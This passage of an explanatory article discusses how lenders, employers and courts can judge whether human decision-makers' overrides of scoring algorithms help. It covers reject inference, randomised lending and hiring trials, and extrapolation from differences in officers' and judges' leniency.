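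Kozodoi and colleagues simulated overrides by generating applicants with three characteristics that predict default and hiding one from the scorecard. They overrode a share of the scorecard's decisions according to the hidden characteristic, as an officer with useful private information might. A Heckman model, of the same family as the bivariate probit, performed badly when there were few overrides but beat extended self-learning once overrides passed 20% of applications (25% in their discussion of the result). In the running example, officers override 1,000 of 10,000 decisions, or 10%.

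The simulation compared scorecards, so it doesn't show how well the Heckman model would estimate D. It also made the hidden information useful by design, whereas a lender judging its officers wants to find out whether it is useful.

### When accuracy rises and recall collapses

Lenders periodically rebuild their scores, and each new score determines whose outcomes they see next. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, studied reject inference over such a retraining cycle. According to Bücker, they found that it can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly. Recall is the share of target cases, such as defaults, that it identifies.

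The three-band lender from the previous section illustrates how accuracy can be high while recall is low, though it was not part of their experiment. If the lender flags any band with a default rate of at least 10%, it flags only the bottom band, where 30 of the 200 accepted applicants defaulted. It therefore catches 30 of the 114 defaults among its 1,700 borrowers, a recall of 26%. It misses the other 84 defaults and wrongly flags 170 people who repaid, so its accuracy is 85%.

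Now the lender applies a hard cutoff of 50%, which labels all 1,300 rejected applicants as repaid. The bottom band then has 30 defaults among 1,000 people, or 3%, so it looks like the safest of the three. The new score flags nobody, so its recall on the same 1,700 borrowers falls to zero, but its accuracy rises to 93% because most of them repaid. A lender that looked only at accuracy would think the new score was better and would start lending to people it had rightly considered risky.

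### The German bank again

Crook and Banasik could compare techniques with real outcomes, as could Kozodoi and colleagues. In 2013 Bücker and two co-authors used the German bank's data for a different check, which most lenders could run, of whether the data contain enough information for the technique to work at all. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of the accepted applicants defaulted. Bücker and his co-authors estimated how strongly acceptance depended on creditworthiness beyond what the application form showed, which is very close to estimating how much private information went into the bank's decisions.

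Bücker first reproduced the 2013 results almost to the last printed decimal, so his criticisms concern the analysis that he and his co-authors ran. The model's weak point was its shadow variable, months at the current address. Nobody had checked in 2013 whether this variable predicted default, and it barely did (a chi-squared of 0.33, against a usual standard of 10).

The bank's credit bureau score was the only one of 13 characteristics to meet that standard, with a value of 16.8. But it also had the third-strongest link to acceptance, which rules it out as a shadow variable.

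According to Bücker's 95% range, the bank's odds of accepting people who would repay were between 1.6 and about 630,000 times its odds of accepting people who would default. The 99% range has no lower limit, so at that level the data can't rule out that the bank favoured people who would default. Bücker cautions that he hasn't established how often ranges calculated this way contain the true value.

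If the running example's lender had estimated the same range for its officers, it still could not tell whether their overrides reduced defaults. The overrides break even when those odds are about 2.1 times as high. If the odds were 1.6 times as high, about 9% of the declined applicants would have defaulted, and the overrides increased defaults. At the top of the range, nearly all of the declined applicants would have defaulted, and the overrides reduced defaults.

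A shortage of data doesn't seem to be the reason. Bücker repeated the search on applications made in 2014 to Lending Club, the online lender that also appeared in the RMT-Net study. Of the 1,839,397 applications, 223,102 received loans, and 41,161 of those loans ended in default. None of the six characteristics he examined was usable. The credit score predicted default best, but by his measure it influenced acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

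Lending Club had a minimum credit score, and 66% of the applicants it turned down were below the lowest score it funded. An analyst could easily miss how much this cutoff mattered. If the analysis assumes the credit score has a linear effect, it can't represent the cutoff, and the score appears to influence acceptance only about as strongly as it predicts default.

These tests can't prove that every characteristic is invalid. A genuine shadow variable would also be somewhat associated with acceptance, because it predicts default and the lender tries to avoid defaults. But Bücker also gives a general argument for why the search keeps failing.

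### Why the search fails

A score built to predict repayment will use any available characteristic that improves the prediction, and that characteristic then affects who gets a loan. So no available characteristic can both improve the prediction and be unrelated to selection.

Bücker identifies three exceptions. The first is the case mentioned earlier, in which the score's formula can't represent how a characteristic matters. But the analyst then needs information about who defaults that the score doesn't capture, and Bücker isn't sure anyone can have it in advance. The second is when the lender built the score to predict something else, such as default within a year when the analyst cares about the whole loan. The third is when the lender built it on a different population.

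The same reasoning applies to loan officers to the extent that they try to pick people who will repay. An officer who thinks a long employment history is a good sign will approve more people who have one, just as a recruiter who values relevant experience will favour candidates who have it. The application form is therefore unlikely to contain a variable we could use to measure how much either of them knows.

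### Missing-at-random methods assume the answer

Without such a variable, most analysts go back to assuming that outcomes are missing at random. In the running example, reweighting, fuzzy augmentation and extrapolated probabilities all assign the 500 declined applicants the 6% default rate of their look-alikes, so under each method the overrides appear to have raised the lender's default rate by 0.5 percentage points.

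The lender would get this result whether its officers had declined people at random or had identified 100 future defaulters. Only the officers' private information could make the declined applicants differ from their look-alikes, and the method assumes that this information makes no difference. The conclusion that overrides hurt by 0.5 points is therefore correct only if the officers knew nothing useful about the people they declined.

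The assumption also counts officers' skill at approving applicants but not their skill at declining them. Suppose, as before, that the model predicted a 15% default rate for the approval overrides, and 12% defaulted. Those three points of apparent skill count in the officers' favour because they show up in real repayments. If the officers had been just as good at declining applicants, the people they declined would have defaulted at 9%, not the assumed 6%, and the overrides would have raised the default rate by only 0.25 points.

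Worse, officers can get less credit the better they are. Suppose the model would accept 1,000 applicants with identical recorded data, 80 of whom would default, and officers decline 200 of the 1,000.

| | Officers decline at random | Officers spot some of the risky ones |
|---|---|---|
| **Defaulters among the 200 declined** | 16 | 40 |
| **Default rate among the 800 accepted** | 8% | 5% |
| **Defaults the method assigns to the 200** | 16 | 10 |

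The method counts only 10 of the 40 defaulters the skilled officers kept out, but all 16 of those the unskilled officers kept out. The skilled officers made the accepted group safer by declining risky applicants, and the method uses that safer group to estimate how often the declined applicants would have defaulted.

Recent attempts to make reject inference more cautious don't solve this. In *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025) object to "blind extrapolation" from accepted to rejected applicants, so they use an outlier detector to find the rejected applicants closest to the accepted ones, and label those. This makes sense when the concern is that rejected applicants look unlike anyone with a repayment record. But applicants rejected by override had scores good enough for approval, so on paper they look much like accepted applicants. A method that relies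 on similarity would tend to treat them as some of the safest cases to label, even though an officer may have known something more about them.

Parcelling with a multiplier above 1 avoids assuming that officers know nothing, but the analyst still has to assume how much they know. To measure this, the lender needs evidence from outside its ordinary records, such as repayments on loans it approved at random.

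### Treating agreement among experts as an outcome

It is also possible to make the opposite assumption, that the people who made the decisions were right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, by De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, does this in a limited way. They start from the observation that reweighting can't help with a kind of case that experts always reject. Their method works like this:

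1. Train a model to predict what the experts would decide. This is straightforward, since every case has a decision.
2. Find the cases that experts would almost never accept, such as those with a predicted chance below 5%.
3. Add these cases to the training data, using the experts' decision as if it were the outcome.
4. Train the outcome model on the enlarged data, with reweighting if needed to correct the remaining bias.

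De-Arteaga and colleagues tested it on data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers there choose which referrals to investigate, and for those the data show whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. The method made no difference to the model's overall performance, probably because there were few referrals that workers were almost certain to screen out.

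In a second test, the researchers altered the data so that the cases workers confidently screened out would never have led to a placement. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on those cases, and the added labels fixed this. So the method can pass on what experts know when their confident judgments are correct, which the altered data guaranteed here.

Applied to a lender, the method would leave most rejection overrides unlabeled. Officers in the running example approve 92% of the people the model would accept, so few of those they decline belong to a group they almost always decline. But suppose that 100 of the 500 declined applicants are taxi drivers, whom every officer turns down. The method would label all 100 as defaults. If we assume the other 400 would default at their look-alikes' rate of 6%, they add 24 defaults. D is then 124, and the overrides appear to have avoided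 64 defaults.

If the officers merely share a prejudice about taxi drivers, and taxi drivers repay like anyone else with their scores, D is 30 and the overrides added 30 defaults. The officers' agreement looks the same either way. An employer whose recruiters all reject people with a long career gap would have the same problem, because the method would record all those candidates as bad hires.

De-Arteaga and colleagues state the assumption openly and say they plan to study what happens when experts agree because of shared misconceptions. They also suggest a more modest use, finding cases where the outcome model disagrees with the experts' usual decision. Either the model or the experts must be wrong about those cases. A lender could investigate overrides in those cases first, although the disagreement alone won't show who is right.

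### Reject inference can still improve a scorecard

Lenders may still be right to use reject inference for its original purpose. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a debate between specialists who attribute any benefit to pure chance and others who expect moderate gains. There is some evidence that lacking outcomes for rejected applicants costs lenders money. *The Impact of a Sample Bias on Consumer Credit Scoring Performance* studied a mail-order company that had data on orders it would normally reject, and found that leaving those orders out significantly affected both the score's performance and profit.

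A scorecard can also remain useful despite errors that would make a judgment of overrides wrong. Suppose officers decline one in twelve of the applicants with a given score, and the eleven they accept default at 6%. If the declined applicants would have defaulted at 20%, the true rate for everyone with that score is about 7.2%. A scorecard that predicts 6% is off by 1.2 points, but it may still rank people correctly. When judging the overrides, the same error makes a 0.67-point reduction in the default rate look like a 0.5-point increase.

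Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that extended self-learning would earn Monedo $2.97 more per loan than ignoring the rejected applicants, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the debt in a default. They estimate a much larger gain, $29.27 per loan, from using their method for evaluating scores, described in the previous section, to choose how many applicants to accept.

Kozodoi and colleagues also used that evaluation method to forecast the default rate a score would produce. Their typical error was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when they looked only at accepted applicants. This is some of the better evidence that inferred outcomes can be roughly right on average. However, the lender's old scores could explain its rejections, and a score can't explain why an officer rejected someone it would have approved.

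But even scorecard builders should be careful when drawing conclusions from accepted borrowers. Bücker looked at nine characteristics that significantly predicted default among the German bank's accepted existing customers. When he estimated how they predicted default among all existing customers who applied, three were no longer significant, even though he assumed outcomes were missing at random. He then allowed applicants who would repay to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as otherwise identical applicants who would default. Only the effect of being in the worst credit bureau class still had a clear direction.

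If reject inference does produce a better score, the lender has to judge its officers' decisions against that score. Some past overrides will agree with it, and some decisions that agreed with the old score will become overrides. The lender can recount the overrides if it has kept every application. But the applicants whom officers rejected against the new score's recommendation will still have no repayment records.

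## Observing outcomes for applicants who would have been rejected

To learn how its declined applicants would have repaid, a lender can lend to some of them. If it chooses them at random, their default rate is a fair estimate for everyone its officers declined, regardless of what the officers knew. The microlender Monedo did this, but it had no officers whose decisions could be evaluated.

In the running example, the lender needs outcomes only for the 500 rejection overrides. Suppose a computer picks some of them at random, the lender offers them its normal terms, and 17% default. Then D, the number of the 500 who would have defaulted, is about 85. The approval overrides produced 60 defaults, so the two kinds of override together prevented about 25 defaults and lowered the lender's default rate by about 0.42 percentage points.

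Reweighting and similar techniques produced the opposite result, 30 extra defaults, because they applied a 6% default rate to people whose true rate was almost three times as high.

### A second look at rejected borrowers in South Africa

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, report an experiment of this kind at eight branches of a South African lender. The lender made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. A credit scoring model screened out the weakest applicants and recommended whether to approve, but branch staff made the final decision. Senior managers suspected the staff were too strict.

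About 3,000 people applied for a first loan during two months in 2004, and the experiment added some steps to the usual process:

1. Loan officers approved 1,405 applicants as normal. They divided the others into 705 "egregious" rejects, for reasons such as suspected fraud or a terrible credit history, and 787 marginal ones.
2. A computer randomly told the officers to approve some of the marginal applicants. Those with better credit scores had a 50% chance and the rest had a 25% chance. It picked 325 people.
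3. The branch manager made the final decision. Applicants never learned that chance had played a part.

Branches lent to only 172 of the 325. Branch managers' pay depended partly on how their loans performed, and the lender didn't change this for the experiment.

By May 2005, 71.5% of these borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those approved normally. The lender made an average profit of about $32 on each second-look loan and $45 on each normal one. The samples are too small to be sure of either difference.

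The results look different for applicants with high and low credit scores:

| Share who had not repaid in full | Approved normally | Approved on a second look |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher credit scores** | 21.7% of 1,110 | 32.2% of 87 |
| **Lower credit scores** | 30.8% of 295 | 24.7% of 85 |
| **All** | 23.6% of 1,405 | 28.5% of 172 |

Among people with higher scores, those whom officers had first rejected were about 1.5 times as likely not to repay in full as those officers had approved. Among people with lower scores, the rejected applicants did slightly better than the approved ones, although that difference could easily be chance. So the officers may have been good at spotting risky applicants with decent scores, which is the skill that rejection overrides require. But each group covers a wide range of scores, so some of the higher risk may reflect score differences that were also available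 to the model. Karlan and Zinman also don't separate out the applicants whom staff had rejected against the model's recommendation.

A bigger difficulty is that the 172 borrowers aren't a random sample of the rejected applicants, because branch managers chose which of the 325 to accept. About 49 of the 172 failed to repay in full. The failure rate for all 325 could therefore be anywhere from 15%, if the other 153 would all have repaid in full, to 62%, if none of them would have.

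This didn't matter much for Karlan and Zinman, who wanted to know what happens when a lender encourages its staff to take more risks. But a lender judging its officers would need branches to make nearly every loan the computer picked. Excluding those loans when calculating staff pay would remove one reason for staff to refuse them.

### Interviewing candidates whom screeners would reject

Cowgill ran a hiring experiment in which human screeners couldn't block the candidates an algorithm chose. A large company had trained the algorithm on four years of applications to predict which candidates for a software engineering job would get an offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applications and estimated that roughly 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer.

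Half of these 800 candidates, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. The others went through human screening as usual. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment, and the company's records made it look as though a human screener had selected everyone they met.

Cowgill could estimate how the rejected candidates would have done without knowing exactly who they were. Human screeners interviewed about 50% of the ordinary group, while about 80% of the automatic group had interviews. (The remaining 20% in each group withdrew first.) The extra interviews must have gone to people whom the screeners would have rejected. Their success rate is:

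(offers per candidate in the automatic group − offers per candidate in the ordinary group) / (interviews per candidate in the automatic group − interviews per candidate in the ordinary group)

The ratio of extra offers to extra interviews was 37%. With 400 candidates in each group, that would mean about 120 extra interviews and 44 extra offers. The extra candidates interviewed were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners chose, so the screeners had been turning away some strong applicants.

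About 87% of those offered a job accepted. Once hired, they also added and deleted more lines of code per day, which Cowgill calls a rudimentary measure of productivity. If the rounded figures are about right, the productivity finding rests on fewer than 40 extra hires.

To judge the screeners' overrides, the company also needs outcomes for candidates whom the screeners would accept and the algorithm would reject. Cowgill recognises that the relevant comparison usually includes this group, but his 2020 draft doesn't give its pass rate. He did find that the algorithm's choices still passed more often when he limited it to as many interviews as the humans had, which is close to an equal-acceptance comparison.

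This company made an offer to everyone who passed, so interviewing one more candidate didn't take a job from anyone else. An employer with a single vacancy could still use such an experiment to compare interview results. To compare job performance, it would sometimes have to hire the rejected candidate instead of the preferred one.

### How many loans the lender needs

A small trial can show that officers have useful private information without showing that their overrides help. Suppose the lender funds 100 of the 500 rejection overrides and 17 default. The 95% confidence interval for the declined applicants' default rate is about 11% to 26%. The whole interval is above the 6% that their scores suggested, so the officers knew something that the scores missed. But the interval includes the break-even rate of 12%, so the lender can't tell whether the overrides helped.

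Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also commonly test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. To tell 17% from 12% on those terms, the lender needs this many overrides of each kind:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.17 − 0.12)² ≈ 774

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The second bracket measures how much chance variation to expect in the two default rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many cases.

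Officers make 500 overrides of each kind per 10,000 applications, so the lender would need about 15,500 applications if it funds every rejection override. If it funds only some, the trial takes longer, but the lender funds fewer rejection overrides in total because it collects more approval overrides in the meantime.

| Share of rejection overrides funded | Applications needed | Rejection overrides funded | Expected defaults among them |
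|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 15,500 | 774 | 132 |
| **Half** | 24,300 | 608 | 103 |
| **One in five** | 50,900 | 509 | 87 |

These figures apply to the officers as a group. Judging each of 20 officers equally well would take about 20 times as many applications. The lender must also wait for the outcomes, which is easier with four-month loans than with five-year ones.

### Funding every application

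A lender could fund every applicant for a while, as the British lender did in 1997, and record its officers' decisions without acting on them. It would then have outcomes for all four combinations of model recommendation and officer decision, so it could compare each officer with the model at that officer's own acceptance rate.

However, the lender would learn little about its current overrides from most of the extra loans. In the running example, 3,500 of the 4,000 extra loans per 10,000 applications would go to people whom both the officers and the model would decline. These loans would be useful mainly if the lender also wanted to rebuild its model or move its cut-off.

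Two recent experiments with microloans may have used this design. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied people who evaluated loan applications with help from an algorithm. Some of these people could see the main reasons for its recommendations. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that people and the algorithm working together rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

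According to Lu, the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons were better at choosing when to disagree with it, particularly when those reasons seemed inconsistent with each other, though they didn't disagree much more often. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

To count good borrowers wrongly rejected, the researchers needed to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Lu doesn't say in the interview whether the company funded every application. If it did, the result is direct evidence that these overrides helped. If it funded only approved applications, the number of wrongful rejections must be an estimate, and its reliability depends on how the researchers made it.

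The same question applies to *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang's field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. It found that evaluators made better approval decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations.

A lender that randomly approved some applicants in the past may not need to make any new loans. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register planned experiments, proposed asking people to review applications to a digital lender. While testing its product, the lender had randomly approved about 60–65% of the applications that its algorithm would otherwise have rejected. The researcher could therefore compare the reviewers' decisions with repayments across the whole range of applicants.

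The lender has already made the loans in such a trial, so reviewers can't affect how they turn out. The plan was to tell reviewers that their approvals would release real money, presumably so that they would take the task seriously. Reviewers would work from a file on a screen, so the trial couldn't measure what a loan officer learns by talking to an applicant.

### What it costs the lender and the borrowers

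Lending to people rejected by override is cheaper than lending to a random sample of all rejected applicants, because their scores are good enough for approval. Under the earlier assumptions, a $1,000 loan to one of them earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $450 if the borrower defaults. With a 17% default rate, the average loan makes $6.50, so a trial of 774 such loans would roughly break even before running costs. If the lender loses 90% of what a defaulter owes, the average loan loses about $68 and the trial costs about $53,000.

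An employer that runs this experiment has to pay for extra interviews, and it pays more if it also hires the applicants who pass, especially if they then do badly in the job. The company in Cowgill's study chose its 10% threshold partly because it could manage only a limited number of extra interviews.

The loans also harm some of the borrowers. About 132 of the 774 would default on loans that an officer had seen some reason to refuse. In the South African experiment, people who fell behind could face calls from debt collectors, court summonses and deductions from their wages.

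Even so, the applicants the computer picked there seem to have been better off on average. Six to twelve months later, they were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the other marginal applicants, and 6 points less likely to report hunger in their household. They also showed some signs of greater stress. Their credit scores were no worse after one or two years.

These averages don't show how the 49 borrowers who failed to repay in full fared, and people offered larger or longer loans might do worse. But the experiment only turned rejections into approvals, which makes it easier to defend than a trial that randomly refuses loans to people who would normally get them.

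Lending law also limits whom a trial can include. The European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from November 2026, allows lenders to grant consumer credit only if an assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. American mortgage lenders must determine in good faith that the borrower can afford the payments. A trial that funded the riskiest applicants could easily break such rules. Applicants whom officers rejected against the model's recommendation are a less difficult case, since the model would approve them, but the lender still can't ignore what its officers found.

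A sensible lender would leave some people out of the draw, such as those whom officers suspect of fraud. Suppose this removes 50 of the 500 rejection overrides, and a random sample of the rest defaults at 17%. The other 450 would then have about 77 defaults, more than the 60 among the approval overrides, so the estimate would favour the officers however many of the 50 would have defaulted. If the sample had a lower default rate, leaving out those 50 people could make the verdict uncertain.

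### Officers who know about the draw

A trial may change the decisions it is supposed to measure. Officers who know that a computer will reverse some of their rejections might reject more people, because an applicant they wrongly reject could still get a loan. Others might reject fewer, because the trial could expose their mistakes. In the South African experiment, an officer could have kept the computer from reconsidering an applicant by calling that applicant an egregious reject.

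Cowgill's results suggest that such effects could be large. Screeners agreed with 60% of the algorithm's choices, excluding candidates who had withdrawn, when they did not know that the algorithm had made them. They agreed with 85% of its choices in the automatic group, after the company told them that the algorithm had suggested an interview.

Disagreement fell from 40% to 15%, perhaps because some screeners trusted the algorithm more than their own judgment and others saw little point in objecting when the candidate was getting an interview anyway.

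The computer should therefore make its draw only after an officer has recorded a final decision and the reason for it. The lender can also fund only a small share of rejections, so that officers know their decisions will usually stand. However, if the lender in the running example funded one in five rejections, it would need more than three times as many applications as if it funded them all.

Keeping the trial secret from officers avoids some of these problems, but they may notice that people they declined have loans. Comparing override rates before and during the trial provides a partial check. If officers normally reject 5% of applicants by override and this rises to 8% during the trial, the random sample includes people they would previously have accepted, so its default rate isn't a good estimate of how applicants rejected by earlier overrides would have performed.

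The people who manage the loans or supervise the new hires also shouldn't know which applicants came from the draw. If they chase these borrowers harder for payment or give these hires less help, the outcomes won't show how the applicants would have done under normal treatment.

### Loans from other lenders

Some declined applicants have outcomes on loans elsewhere. In *How Costly Is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used American credit data and could observe other loans for over 90% of applicants. With that much coverage, a lender can learn something about almost everyone it turned down without lending to them.

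Suppose 450 of the 500 applicants rejected by override have loans elsewhere, and 72 of them (16%) fall seriously behind. The outcomes of the other 50 are unknown, so there could be between 72 and 122 defaults. If falling behind elsewhere meant the same as defaulting on this lender's loan, the overrides would have reduced defaults even if the total were only 72.

Falling behind on a loan elsewhere may not be equivalent to defaulting on this lender's loan. The lender can compare the two rates among accepted applicants, because it can see both outcomes for them. Suppose accepted applicants with the same scores as the declined ones default on the lender's own loans at a rate of 6% but fall behind elsewhere at 10%. The declined applicants' rate of 16% elsewhere is 1.6 times as high. Applying that ratio to the 6% gives a default rate of 9.6%, or 48 defaults, and the overrides appear to have added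 12 defaults.

The second calculation is more careful, but it assumes that the officers' information predicts trouble equally well on any loan. If the officers were looking for problems with the loan the applicant wanted, the ratio could be too low. A 17% default rate in a random sample would show that the ratio was too low.

Declined applicants who later get a loan elsewhere have passed another lender's checks, so they may be safer than those who don't. Using only loans that began before the application avoids this problem, but it excludes people who had no credit at the time. Officers may rely most on their own judgement with those applicants, since the model has little data about them.

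The original decision can also affect what happens on other loans. In the South African survey, paying off other debts was the most common reason for borrowing. An accepted applicant might use the new loan to make payments on an old one, while a declined applicant might fall behind on theirs. Accepted applicants would then look safer than declined ones even if both groups had been equally risky when they applied.

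The decision can even affect who appears in the data. Karlan and Zinman found that being picked by the computer made people about 7 percentage points more likely to have a numerical credit score a year later. Analysts who looked only at people with scores would therefore be comparing slightly different kinds of applicant.

Asking people about their other loans instead may not help, because about half of the survey respondents who had borrowed from this lender in the previous year reported no borrowing.

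### Careers at other employers

An employer could similarly look at how the candidates it rejected fared elsewhere, such as whether they found a similar job, how long they stayed and whether they were promoted. Public career profiles might provide some of this information. Performance reviews are harder to get, and Cowgill points out that another firm's assessment may have little to do with how well a candidate would suit this employer.

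Other employers may share the screeners' blind spots. The candidates whom only the algorithm would have chosen did better in interviews and wrote more code once hired, but they were 12% less likely to show evidence of competing job offers when they negotiated their salaries. Judging them by demand from other employers would have made them look weaker than average and made the screeners seem right to reject them.

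## Using differences between decision-makers to fill in missing outcomes

Loan officers differ in leniency, the share of comparable applicants that each one accepts. A lender can use these differences to learn something about declined applicants without funding them or tracing their loans elsewhere. If one officer refuses a baker whose accounts look thin and a more lenient colleague lends to a similar baker, the lender can see from the colleague's records how such a loan turns out.

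For this to work, both officers need to see the same mix of applicants. Over enough cases they will, if applicants are assigned quasi-randomly, by rota, queue or another process that ignores their characteristics. The generous officer then sees forged payslips and failing shops about as often as the strict one does, even though the model's data includes no record of these problems. The comparison therefore allows for such private information, whereas reweighting and most other reject inference techniques assume there is none.

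### Removing loans from a lenient officer's records

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which compares a model with a person using only outcomes the lender has observed. Suppose a lender's most lenient officer approves 800 of every 1,000 applicants, and a strict officer approves 600 of every 1,000 comparable ones.

1. Start with the lenient officer's 800 loans, of which 80 defaulted (10%).
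2. Rank those 800 borrowers by the model's score.
3. Remove the riskiest 200, leaving 600, as many as the strict officer approved. The 200 removed loans include 44 of the defaults.
4. Compare default rates. The 600 remaining loans have 36 defaults (6.0%), and the strict officer's 600 loans have 45 (7.5%).

Contraction avoids missing outcomes because it only removes loans. An analyst can estimate what would have happened with fewer loans by deleting some from the records, and faces unknown outcomes only when adding loans that nobody made. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to bail, and Angelova and colleagues cite that study as influential evidence that an algorithm can do substantially better than a judge working alone.

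However, the 6.0% is the result of the lenient officer turning away 200 people and the model then turning away another 200, not of the model working alone. If the officer keeps out everyone with a forged payslip, the model's result benefits from that screening.

Suppose the lenient officer approved 560 of the 600 applicants with the best scores, and 32 of them defaulted. Contraction replaces the 40 she declined with her next-best 40 borrowers, four of whom defaulted. The model alone would have lent to the 40 she declined, so its default rate could be anywhere from 5.3%, if all 40 repaid, to 12.0%, if none did. It would still beat the strict officer's 7.5% unless at least 13 of the 40 defaulted, which would mean the lenient officer had chosen her refusals very well.

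Contraction also can't be used to evaluate acceptance rates above the lenient officer's 80%, or to judge the lenient officer herself, because nobody more lenient has made the loans she refused. It needs many cases too. With 1,000 applicants per officer, a gap between 6.0% and 7.5% could easily be due to chance, but with 10,000 each it would fairly clearly be a real difference.

### Estimating what an officer who approved everyone would see

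In the running example, the model would approve 6,000 applicants, and officers declined 500 of them. D is the number of those 500 who would have defaulted. If one officer approved everyone the model would approve, that officer's default rate would apply to all 6,000. Subtracting the defaults among the 5,500 approved applicants from the total implied by that rate would give D. No such officer exists, but an analyst can estimate the rate by extrapolating from the other officers' results.

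Suppose that three of the lender's officers have these records for applicants the model would approve:

| Officer | Share accepted | Default rate among those accepted | Defaults per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 80% | 3.6% | 2.88 |
| **Middling** | 85% | 4.2% | 3.57 |
| **Lenient** | 95% | 5.4% | 5.13 |

The default rate rises by 0.12 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the acceptance rate. Extending that straight line to 100% acceptance gives a default rate of 6.0%, or 360 defaults among the 6,000. The 5,500 whom officers approved had 275 defaults, so D is 85, or 17% of the 500. The approval overrides produced 60 defaults, so the overrides as a whole avoided 25. This matches the random trial's result without requiring the lender to make extra loans.

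But the default rate may not keep rising in a straight line. If it flattened out above 95% acceptance and reached only 5.6%, there would be 336 defaults among the 6,000 applicants. D would be 61, or 12.2% of the declined applicants, and the overrides would have avoided only one default. A difference of 0.4 percentage points in the overall default rate therefore removes almost the whole benefit. The 500 applicants officers declined are a twelfth of the 6,000, so any error in the overall rate becomes twelve times as large in the estimate for them.

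The records help somewhat in choosing between the line and the curve. The lenient officer approved ten more applicants per 100 than the middling one and had 1.56 more defaults, so the extra loans defaulted at about 15.6%. The straight line implies that the last five per 100, whom even the lenient officer refused, would have defaulted at 17.4%. The curve implies a rate of 9.4%, which would make them safer than the extra applicants she approved.

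That is hard to believe if she is reasonably good at spotting risky applicants, but quite possible if she refuses people because of their accent or her mood. So the analyst's choice between a line and a curve partly depends on how good the officers' refusals are, which is what the lender was trying to find out.

Chance variation is a problem even when the shape is right. To estimate a 5.4% default rate to within 0.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, a lender needs about 12,000 loans from officers as lenient as this one. The lender makes only 5,500 loans to applicants the model would approve for every 10,000 applications, and most officers are probably stricter than this one. A random trial needs far fewer loans because it samples the declined applicants directly.

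### A court with 62 judges and one algorithm

Angelova and colleagues applied this kind of extrapolation to bail cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm there adds up points for things like age and previous convictions, gives each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention, but the judge makes the final decision. The outcome is pretrial misconduct, meaning a released defendant misses a court date or is arrested again before the case ends.

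The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges, who released 83% of defendants. According to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. They still paid attention to the recommendations, since release rates drop by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes from release to detain.

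The court runs day and night with judges on a rota, so which judge a defendant gets depends largely on the time of arrest. Angelova and colleagues compare judges within the same kind of shift and period, and confirm that within these groups, different judges' defendants are similar on every recorded characteristic.

They compare the judges with the algorithm as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off on the algorithm's risk score and keep only the defendants at or below it.
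2. For each judge, calculate the share of these defendants the judge released and the misconduct rate among them.
3. Fit a straight line through the judges' results and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release. This estimates what would happen if the algorithm released everyone up to that cut-off.
4. Repeat this for cut-offs that would release between just under 70% and 100% of all defendants, and join up the results.
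5. Compare each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at that judge's own release rate.
6. Estimate what share of judges truly do worse than the algorithm, allowing for the fact that chance makes some judges look better or worse than they are.

With everyone released, the line gives a misconduct rate of 14.7%, with a standard error (a measure of chance variation) of 1.0 percentage point. For defendants the algorithm would release, it gives 13.8%, with a standard error of 0.8.

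### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

At the judges' existing release rates, their discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, both in their 2023 working paper and in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In the working paper, they also calculate that using the algorithm to release the same number of people would prevent about 300 offences a year, including missed court dates.

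They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. The misconduct rate among the people judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% the line predicts if the court released everybody. This finding is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

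The main result depends much less on the exact extrapolation than the conclusion about the lender does. The algorithm would release about 84% of defendants, almost the same share as the judges did, so the earlier break-even calculation applies. The published averages imply that about 29% of the defendants released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct, compared with about 14% of those whom both the judge and the algorithm would release.

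The overrides would break even only if the people judges detained against the algorithm's advice would have had a misconduct rate of about 27% if released, nearly twice that of the released defendants who also had low scores. The straight line implies a rate of about 10%, and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is about 23%, still below the break-even rate.

These figures for detained defendants are rough. When Angelova and colleagues fitted the line mainly to judges with high release rates, the misconduct rate for everyone the algorithm would release fell from 13.8% to 12.8%. By the same arithmetic, only about 1% of the people in this group whom judges detained would have committed misconduct. That seems too low, because they generally had longer criminal records than the defendants the judges released. The conclusion about the judges is the same with either estimate, but a lender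 shouldn't expect the method to give an accurate default rate for its declined applicants.

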